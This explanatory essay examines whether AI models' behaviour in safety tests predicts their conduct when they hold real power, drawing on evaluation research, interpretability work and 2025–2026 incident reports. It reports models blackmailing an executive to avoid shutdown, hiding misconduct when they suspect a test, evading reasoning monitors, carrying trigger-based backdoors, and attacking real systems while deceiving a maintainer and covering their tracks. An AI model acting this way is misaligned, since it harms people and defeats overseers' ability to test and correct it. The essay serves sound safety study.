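One answer is that a system working hard towards a distant goal may in effect search for gaps in its own rules, whereas image-recognition software does not look for pictures it will get wrong. A system that won't lie may find a way to take over without lying. Carlsmith regards this as one of the main difficulties. The search makes small differences between honesty and schmonesty more dangerous, because it could lead the system straight to them.

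Carlsmith also rejects the idea that developers need an AI system they could trust as a dictator. He wants systems that follow instructions safely, which includes rejecting any plan that involves resisting shutdown. Such a system's values don't have to be as good as a dictator's would, just as a treasurer whom the council can dismiss doesn't have to be a saint. He argues that even a system with perfect goals would probably take over to achieve them if it easily could. A system with some desire for power won't necessarily try to seize it, because the risk of failure or an aversion to breaking rules may outweigh that desire, especially if people have left it few ways to succeed.

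Carlsmith writes that Yudkowsky and Soares agree that obedient systems are the better aim for now, but expect developers to fail at that too. They think a superintelligent system would have so many options that it would constantly face situations unlike its training. Carlsmith places his hopes mainly in systems of intermediate ability, which could help people make the next ones safe, so the two sides are partly arguing about different systems. Bob the dictator is a good analogy for the kind of system that worries Soares, but a poor one for a system that people can still restrain.

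### Counting the successes

Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often count the evidence selectively. They treated the erratic behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that AI is hard to control, but were not reassured by the lack of more such incidents. He thinks that people who count bad behaviour as evidence should count good behaviour too.

He is right that if a failure should raise our estimate of the danger, the absence of a failure should lower it. But the drop can be smaller than the rise, just as clean accounts at the chess club were weaker evidence than bad ones. Suppose a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and a dangerous system fails a round of tests 30 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent. A clean round then lowers the chance that the system is dangerous only from 50 to 44 per cent.

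Ten clean rounds would lower the figure to about 7 per cent if each gave the system an independent chance to slip. However, a system that hides its aims well in the first round will probably do so in the tenth. Carlsmith concedes that good conduct is weaker evidence when a system knows which situations developers can safely test and is trying to reach the ones they can't.

### Power in steps

Soares's Bob goes straight from a mock job to the real one. An alignment researcher commenting on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI systems will gain power gradually. Bob would start as an intern, then do more senior work and manage teams of other Bobs. Later he might become the actual mayor of a town and then govern a province. Each job would have real consequences, so people would see increasingly large failures long before any Bob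 ruled the world. To keep people from seeing them, the Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while they were still imperfect at other tasks.

Another commenter answers that gradual progress does not remove the gap between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them. Developers may improve their monitoring after every failure, but they can't find out whether it works on a system that could take over until such a system exists. The patient treasurer in the previous section posed the same problem, because she passed every step until the last.

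The researcher replies that one generation of AI systems is unlikely to hide its intentions so that a later generation can act. This seems a strong point against concealment. A treasurer who waits for a chance to steal expects to take the money herself, but a system that developers will soon replace gains nothing by waiting, unless it cares what its successors achieve. The reply doesn't address a disposition that has not yet been triggered, because a system with such a disposition has nothing to hide. Many generations could sincerely behave well because none of them had a real chance to take over.

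Gradual steps are most useful if small chances at power bring out the same dispositions as large ones. One participant in the LessWrong discussion says that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a new setting need not matter. Another thinks this change of setting obviously matters, because only a system that can win has much incentive to try to take power. The same commenter allows that a system with a 10 per cent chance of winning might try anyway if it expected more powerful rivals soon. People would then get a warning, though they might fix the visible fault and carry on. The researcher who proposed the steps also admits that people might explain such failures away.

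### What the human record supports

Research on people suggests that tests can be informative. Cheating at dice, honesty scores and a party's contempt for democratic rules all gave some indication of conduct elsewhere. Bob's country would probably learn something from his time as mock dictator too, if only whether he misbehaves even when people are watching.

The evidence also gives little support to the claim that good conduct under low stakes carries over to power and temptation. Most of the student leaders who got extra power broke a rule they had endorsed, and strict parking enforcement in New York hid large differences in diplomats' willingness to park illegally.

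Earlier conduct best predicted how people would use great power when that conduct already involved power, as it did for Washington and Chávez. The country would therefore learn more about Bob if he really ran the town and controlled its police. But this would also make the test more dangerous for the townspeople, and AI developers face the same trade-off.

Most of the human findings also compare people with one another, whereas the developer of a powerful AI system needs to know how likely that system is to seize control. A system that is less likely than others to do so may still be quite likely to. For people, base rates give some guidance: 30 per cent of presidents who reached their term limits tried to stay. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI systems with a real chance to take over.

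That figure for presidents also shows that comparing AI systems with humans would provide little reassurance. Carlsmith notes that the same doubts would arise about a person who could take over the world, since power might corrupt that person too. He suspects that people could come to trust an AI system of roughly human ability more than they would trust a human to refuse such a chance. But he adds that being more trustworthy than a human may not be enough.

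## How testing an AI differs from vetting a person

A town checks the debts of applicants for treasurer because people who owe money are more easily tempted by it. The applicants all have human bodies and had some kind of human upbringing, so the town can guess that they care about money, status, their families and what the neighbours think, and check for problems there. Someone who tests an AI model first has to guess what would tempt it. A model that leaves a simulated bank account alone may be honest, or it may have no use for money.

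*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, lists behaviour that it describes as psychologically alien. In the building game Minecraft, for example, a Claude model kept walling players into a small box to "protect" them from threats, which is something people don't think to check for when they hire a bodyguard.

Because we don't know what AI models might want, a passed test is weaker evidence for a model than for a person. How much weaker depends on how human-like the models are, and researchers disagree about that.

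### Whether models have human-like characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, a 2026 post on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that we can predict a chatbot's behavior fairly well by treating it as a human-like character. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which requires it to represent what the people in novels and on web forums believe and want. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, who answers users.

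Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from training that had unexpected side effects. When researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues think the training made the Assistant more like the sort of person who would sabotage code. The side effect disappeared when researchers openly asked for insecure code in the training prompts. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully. In a similar experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the internal pattern that most strongly controlled the change was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

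If they are right, models may have learned the trait view from human writing. Novelists and journalists tend to write as though someone who cheats in one thing will cheat in another. A model that learned about character from such writing could behave more consistently across situations than real people do. Ordinary tests would then reveal more about the model than twelve years at a chess club reveal about a treasurer. This is speculation, but researchers could test it.

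A model with a human-like character may still be dangerous. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. They also consider that a model might simulate a whole story as well as a character. The story could resemble the television series *Breaking Bad*, whose hero starts out decent and becomes a criminal. A model given power might then become corrupt because so many characters in stories do.

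Evolution never gave AI systems a drive for status, which probably makes their good conduct in tests a little more reassuring, but nobody can be confident of that. A model that learned from human text may have picked up a similar drive. It could also seek power as a means to some other goal, without enjoying it.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything. On one view they discuss, the underlying model is an alien creature that plays the Assistant and could stop. On the opposite view, it is more like an operating system, and only the characters it runs have aims. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which a user tossed a coin, with heads meaning a question about dice and tails meaning a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before its training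 as an assistant, the same model had typically given the two outcomes about equal chances. Its preferences so affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing, but Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle which view is right.

Critics object on two grounds. The supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book argues that a model that plays a friendly assistant needn't be friendly, just as a model that plays a grizzled sea captain doesn't become one. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a LessWrong post, accepts the persona account for present models but not for much more intelligent ones. The training text contains no real example of a kind superintelligence. Developers would create a superintelligence by rewarding the model for solving huge numbers of problems, which is nothing like how people grow up, so its values would probably develop differently from ours.

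A commenter on the post replies that motives strengthened during training would mostly persist. The commenter worries instead about a model that only performs virtue and stops once it learns that it is powerful. Power would then reveal the model's character rather than change it, as Caro believes it did with Lyndon Johnson, because the model "was always misaligned, beneath the surface".

In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith treated the question as one for experiments. He pointed out that if capable models had thoroughly alien motives, one would expect them to reason that they wanted a world humans would find worthless and should therefore take over, but nobody had yet caught one doing so. He also warned that even an AI with a human-like character might react strangely to its situation, since no human has ever been in it.

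The persona account seems to explain present chatbots well, but it has had the least testing on systems that hold great power, where it would matter most. And if human psychology does apply to AI models, then their conduct in one situation only weakly predicts their conduct in another, as is true of people.

### Coaching and retraining

Developers train models on the kinds of conduct they later test, so a model that describes itself as friendly is giving the answer that training rewarded. Similarly, a candidate would do very well in the town's interview if she had already sat it ten thousand times and learned after each one which answers the panel liked.

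Good conduct can be real even if it was trained. Parents punish lying until most children lie less, and we call the result honesty. But a test becomes less informative when it closely resembles the training. Suppose 100 models fail a test for lying. Retraining makes 60 of them honest and teaches the other 40 only to recognise that kind of question. All 100 now pass, so the test can't distinguish the honest models from the other 40. A different test that the developers kept out of the training still might.

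Training for one virtue can damage another. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that must keep its instructions confidential. Developers could train it to say that it doesn't know its instructions, or that it can't reveal them. Both answers pass a test of confidentiality, but the first is a lie, and under the persona account, rewarding it would make the model more willing to lie elsewhere.

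Researchers can also change a model's training, predict how it will behave in a new but safe situation, and check the prediction. They can't do the same with a person, because nobody can raise the treasurer again with one change to her childhood. Carlsmith thinks researchers could become very good at such predictions, and that this research has barely begun. But he adds that the method fails if a model deliberately misleads them about how it will behave.

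Training an AI on the conduct being tested makes a pass weaker evidence of how it will act under power and temptation. The ability to retrain could strengthen the whole inference from low-stakes conduct if developers use it to learn how that conduct carries over to higher stakes, but it weakens the inference if they use it only to remove failures from their own tests.

### One candidate, thousands of runs

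Milgram tested each person only once. But researchers can test the same model on every version of an experiment, with no memory carried over between them, and can run each version thousands of times from exactly the same starting point.

A person's next act can't be forecast well from any number of earlier ones, because chance details affect what people do on each occasion. With a model, researchers can repeat the situation they care about and let those details vary. They still can't say what it will do next time, but they can measure how often it does each thing, which no employer could do with a treasurer. If a model misbehaved once in every 1,000 runs, a batch of 3,000 would contain at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. So 3,000 clean runs are good evidence that the rate in that test is below 1 in 1,000.

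OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a version of this that starts from real conversations with users. The company removes identifying details and has different models continue each conversation from the same point. For programming tasks, another model imitates the responses of the software tools, so each model being tested can choose its own actions.

Developers can also freeze a model, whereas the town can't stop a treasurer from becoming hardened by years in office. A frozen model doesn't carry habits from one user to the next unless someone gives it a memory, but its behaviour can still change within a long conversation. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites research in which repeated emotional or self-reflective exchanges made models' behaviour more harmful.

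Temptation is cheaper to stage too. Testing 1,000 people with a $5,000 prize could cost millions, and an ethics committee would stop anyone from telling a real treasurer that she was about to be killed. Researchers routinely tell models that someone plans to shut them down, then give them private information or a way around their supervisors. (Marks and colleagues think it plausible, though highly uncertain, that AI systems have moral status, so such tests may not be free of ethical cost.)

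An AI developer can keep changing a model's situation to see whether it misbehaves, which a vetting officer can't do with a candidate. OpenAI now has AI agents search for situations that tempt a model to misbehave. An agent changes the task, watches what the model does and adapts its next attempt. With this method, the company has found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

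The most secure advantage of AI tests is that testers can repeat and vary situations. The ability to stage temptations is a less secure advantage, because a model may detect the staging. OpenAI says that models are getting better at detecting inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that look deliberately placed, so a test that worked on one generation may not work on the next. Even OpenAI's replays of real conversations can contain such clues.

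### Looking inside

Plato's Glaucon thought we could tell whether a just man loved justice or its rewards only if his reputation were ruined. With an AI model, researchers may be able to look for motives more directly, because they can partly decode its *activations*, the numbers that pass through its network as it produces an answer. They can build a *probe*, a simple program that recognises the pattern of activations that goes with, say, deception. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns that control a model's character traits. Researchers can strengthen or weaken these patterns to see how the model's behaviour changes.

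Developers already examine models' internal activity before release. In 2025 Anthropic used probes to monitor Claude Sonnet 4.5 for traits such as deception and for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In 2026 it examined Claude Mythos Preview with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into separate concepts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists concepts including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". That June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Testers could not have distinguished this from a mistake by observing behaviour alone.

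Anthropic also suppressed the patterns in Claude Opus 4.6 that represent being in a test, which is a little like a town making its treasurer forget that anyone audits the accounts. Some misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, according to the result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real users. With Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention increased deceptive behaviour by more than it had in earlier models, according to the technology site allthings.how, and Anthropic released the model without fully resolving why.

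These methods help mainly with concealment, since a model that is hiding something presumably has to represent what it is hiding. They should help less with a disposition that may leave no trace until something triggers it. Marks and colleagues are more hopeful, because in some experiments the patterns behind a bad character were active in the altered models. But they warn of a *streetlight effect*. Patterns that a model learned from human text may be easier to read than those it developed later, so researchers may mostly find the human-like ones.

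Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. Reading this reasoning is easier than decoding activations, but it is also easier for a model to evade. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from late 2026, evaded such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.

Inspection is an advantage, but it can only supplement watching what a model does, because no one can yet read a model's intentions reliably enough to clear it on inspection alone.

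### What more runs cannot remove

Averaging many acts cancels the accidents of single occasions, but it can't cancel a difference between the test and real use that affects every run. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of test runs and would misbehave in 10 per cent of real cases, because the real temptation is stronger or because it often recognises the test. The typical error in using the tests to estimate the real rate is

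typical error = √(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

Here b is the gap between the test and real use, p is the rate in the test, and n is the number of runs.

| Test runs | Error from chance alone | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 points | 9.1 points |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 8.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.14 points | 8.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 points | 8.0 points |

After the first hundred runs, the developers gain almost nothing except confidence in the wrong number.

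Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so these tests were more useful for choosing between models than for estimating how often any of them would misbehave.

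For ordinary work, developers can compare how models behave in tests with how they behave for real users, and correct for the difference. They can't do this for decisive power, because no AI system has held it. So nobody can say how well a given test predicts what a model would do with a real chance to take over. This is the most serious weakness of AI tests, and few people dispute it.

### Copies and successors

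Requiring two signatures cut the town's risk from 1 in 21 to about 1 in 440, provided the town chose the two officials independently. If both signatories are copies of one model, the risk stays close to 1 in 21. A second copy may catch the first copy's chance mistakes, but if the first would steal in a given situation, the second probably would too.

Suppose 1,000 towns each hire a treasurer from a pool in which 1 in 21 people would abuse the job. About 48 towns will hire someone who would, and the number will almost always be between 30 and 70. If the towns instead all use copies of one AI model with a 1 in 21 chance of a flaw, probably no town has a problem, but if one does, they all do. This doesn't make the tests any weaker. Testing one copy has the advantage of being informative about all the others, but mistakenly passing a flawed model does far more damage than mistakenly passing one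 person.

Shared flaws weaken the evidence when AI models also do the grading. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the models Anthropic used as evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If the errors of any two graders correlate at 0.5, averaging ten graders removes only 45 per cent of the variance in a single grader's error, and no number of graders can remove more than half. Graders from other companies would help, provided they don't share the same blind spots.

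People's abilities change slowly after they take a job, whereas an AI system can gain new tools overnight, and its developers may replace it within months. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that in one exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 in late 2026, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams had produced with the model's help. It gives a figure of 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released that September.

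Carlsmith compares an AI to a simulated human brain. We might get to know the simulated person well and then trust him with an important job, but we shouldn't give him an intelligence-enhancing drug on the same day. Carlsmith recommends testing a model at a fixed level of ability and only then widening its access, so that at least its psychology stays the same when its situation changes.

Developers test each new model, which limits the problem as long as the new tests are as informative as the old ones. But Anthropic assesses the risk of misalignment partly by asking what has changed since the last model, and Mowshowitz fears that this could lead it to keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible. If each new model had only a 5 per cent chance of invalidating an argument that held for the previous one, the argument would have a 60 per cent chance of still holding after ten new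 models. The growth of AI systems' abilities therefore weakens old evidence considerably, and is more likely to do so the longer developers rely on it.

For everyday work, developers can have better evidence about a model than the town will ever have about a treasurer, because they can repeat the situation, look inside the model and check their forecasts against real use. They have much less evidence about a model that could escape human control, because the gap between test and use is largest in that case and nobody can measure it in advance.

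AI companies' own statements leave room for different judgements of how safe their systems are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. OpenAI therefore trains its most advanced models on systems cut off from the live internet, and requires a new safety review before each step towards wider access.

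## What experiments on AI models show about conduct beyond the test

OpenAI had recent reasons to keep its most advanced models off the live internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real targets. Such incidents and controlled experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how far a model's good conduct in ordinary tests carries over to situations its developers had not planned.

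### Whether small misconduct spreads

A treasurer who takes fifty dollars may later take more, either because she was always dishonest or because the first theft changed her. Researchers can test the second possibility on an AI model by training it to misbehave in one narrow way and checking whether its other behavior changes.

Jan Betley and colleagues did this in early 2025 with the insecure-code training described in the previous section. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open model called Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On a few selected questions, the altered GPT-4o gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time. A tester who asked it five such questions would have had a one in three chance of getting no such answer.

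In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, but only when they contained the phrase. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen a well-behaved model, because the disposition would have remained untriggered.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a more realistic case. They gave a model documents about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to cooperate with malicious users and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. Ordinary safety training made the model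 behave well in conversations, but not on longer tasks with software tools. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that common remedies can hide such misconduct, leaving it to appear only in certain contexts.

Betley's team and Anthropic changed a model's character through training, while the Swiss researchers compared pupils who already differed in honesty. The main results on models therefore illustrate change, which is a different question from how closely petty cheating and other rule-breaking go together. In the research on people, that correlation was around 0.2. The results on models look like much stronger evidence that small wrongs lead to large ones, but to learn how well petty cheating predicts worse conduct, researchers would have to compare many models that cheat to different degrees.

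The effect of permission suggests that what an act means can matter more than the act itself, as with politicians who had once broken the law to fight a dictatorship.

### Whether a model behaves better when it suspects a test

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several companies control of the email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Many models threatened to expose him. In another version, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

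This looks like concealment, but the figures can't establish it because Anthropic did not control what the model believed in each run. The model may have been more likely to say the situation was real when it was already heading towards blackmail, or some detail may have affected both. We also don't know whether the model's statement matched what was driving its behaviour.

Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, came closer to identifying a cause. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. So part of the improvement was probably concealment,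 though we can't tell how much.

### What happened on the live internet

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an exercise in which seven models had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. AISI let them use the internet to download tools and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

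In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into publicly used software, and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would overstep elsewhere. One copy of a model left public messages and accounts that later copies found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, although Mythos 5 also overstepped when it had everything it needed. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the models what they were allowed to do on the internet. AISI says it had not been clear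 that models with safety training needed such instructions.

Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that check new packages. The model used a password that one of these machines leaked to enter a firm's live database.

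Anthropic says that its testing before release "did not warn us" of misconduct this severe. It had seen milder examples, such as Claude Fable 5 finding excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. But Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. AISI's earlier results would not have helped much either, because they concerned a different temptation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four other models.

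Mythos 5 deceived the volunteer, but there is little sign that it had been hiding such behaviour from its developers. The forecast more likely failed because they had never put the model in a situation that would bring out this tendency.

### Whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation

During Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was a simulation. If it sincerely believed this, it was mistaken about where it was, and the incident shows little about how it would treat people it knew to be real. Anthropic at first accepted roughly this explanation, but later decided it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote.

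To check, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the original had received from the systems it was using, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. In 88 per cent of replays, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real, up from about 11 per cent. But it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous notice that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of replays.

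Anthropic learned this by changing the evidence and checking whether the model's conduct changed with its statements, which it mostly didn't. A correlation like the one in the blackmail study could not have shown this.

Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar in the AISI incident. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers made up to 16 edits to one of these summaries, each saying that the volunteer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 simulated replays, although when asked directly it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

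They call this *motivated reasoning*, because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the volunteer was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers also have such files.

The conduct of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, depended on permission. In one of the Anthropic incidents, it attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic paused replays of the incident to question the model, it answered 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to enter the company's systems. More evidence that the company was real hardly affected how often it continued (69 per cent before, 67 per cent after). A notice on the company's system that access was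 forbidden reduced this to 23 per cent, mostly harmless browsing, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. This fits Mischel and Shoda's if–then patterns. A tester who had varied only how real the target looked would have missed the effect of permission.

Mythos 5 also changed during the task. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it admitted in as many as 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems, but by the time it published, it almost never did. When Anthropic reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three steps since the reminder. This change over nearly 1,900 actions resembles habituation, but it was partly reversible. The model became more willing to admit possible harm again after it summarised its work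 for the second time.

### Whether models have consistent traits

People's answers to honesty questionnaires gave some indication of whether they would cheat. *The Personality Illusion* (Pengrui Han and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker link in language models. The models' descriptions of their own personalities were fairly stable but did not reliably predict what the models did in tasks. Telling a model to adopt a certain personality changed its answers much more than its behaviour.

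The replays of the AISI incident support the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models, and six often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never continued. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the volunteer was real, just three models showed the gap clearly. Mythos 5 had begun the attack, so the test measures how readily the other models continue a bad plan rather than form one. Still, an interview seems a poor way to vet a model, as it would have been for the student leaders in the payout games.

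Comparing a model's conduct across tests is more useful. In a broader evaluation, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
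| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 looks consistent. It did worst in this exercise, in the original AISI exercise and in Anthropic's simulations of the incidents, where it took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But these are all hacking exercises, so, like Thielmann and colleagues' cheating tasks, they show consistency only across similar situations.

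The two models at the bottom have equally clean records for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replays, where Mythos 5 had already done much of the preparation, so its clean record seems to reflect a lack of opportunity.

The low rates for the newer Anthropic models may partly reflect concealment. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2 per cent of runs, while its successors did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct rather than better recognition of tests. Suppose a model recognises the test in 90 per cent of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10 per cent of the rest. It would score 1 per cent, the same as Opus 5, but would attack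 ten times as often in real situations that it didn't mistake for tests.

The test may have made GPT-6 Astra's conduct look worse than it would be in a real situation. In 89 per cent of runs, it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. Tests may also err in the opposite direction, since a model may behave well because it thinks someone is judging its conduct.

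### Two OpenAI models that changed places

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's own tests suggested that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "better aligned" and says it received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misconduct in a simulation of over 54,000 of the company's programming tasks.

AISI's results later that month put the two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) reported that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 29 per cent of simulated runs, and Sol did in 6 per cent. The rates in the table come from AISI's later analysis. The filters that would normally block such attacks were off, and Astra's suspicions about the simulation may explain some of the difference. Even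 so, a company that had used only OpenAI's figures to choose the safer model for a security exercise might have chosen the wrong one.

In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it completed the worst kind of attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. By the conversion used earlier for Milgram's experiment, this difference is a correlation of about 0.48, slightly larger than the one for having the experimenter give his orders by telephone.

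In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always got the same automated reply, to proceed using its best judgement, and treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs. Astra needed much less encouragement than Milgram's participants, though it may also have believed that less was at stake.

OpenAI did get a warning from its tests of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always describe its actions accurately. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says were not named.

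The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it is hard to keep a model within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Like conscientiousness in the French obedience study, persistence is a virtue only up to a point, and it becomes dangerous when the only way to finish a task is one that nobody has authorised.

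GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests can reveal something important about how a model will behave. Its record was not good, so it does not illustrate any of the three ways a good record can mislead.

### How much power the models had

None of these models had decisive power or a realistic chance of getting it. The executive Claude Opus 4 blackmailed was fictional. The models on the live internet could deceive a few strangers and break into some poorly protected systems, but people could still stop them. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert, and the library also removed Mythos 5's package within an hour.

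The models also had an unusual motive. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that they were trying to do anything except complete the exercise. A model willing to harm strangers for that might do worse for a larger prize, or it might have no interest in power because it is only trying to finish its task. The incidents don't show which is true, because nobody offered the models anything else to pursue.

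In this research, the closest equivalent to gaining power is becoming more capable. Attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to Sol and then Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because more capable models could overcome obstacles that had stopped earlier ones. If so, some of what looked like restraint in the earlier models was inability, which testers could have discovered by making the attack easier. Anthropic's later models attacked less despite being more capable, but they were also better at recognising the test.
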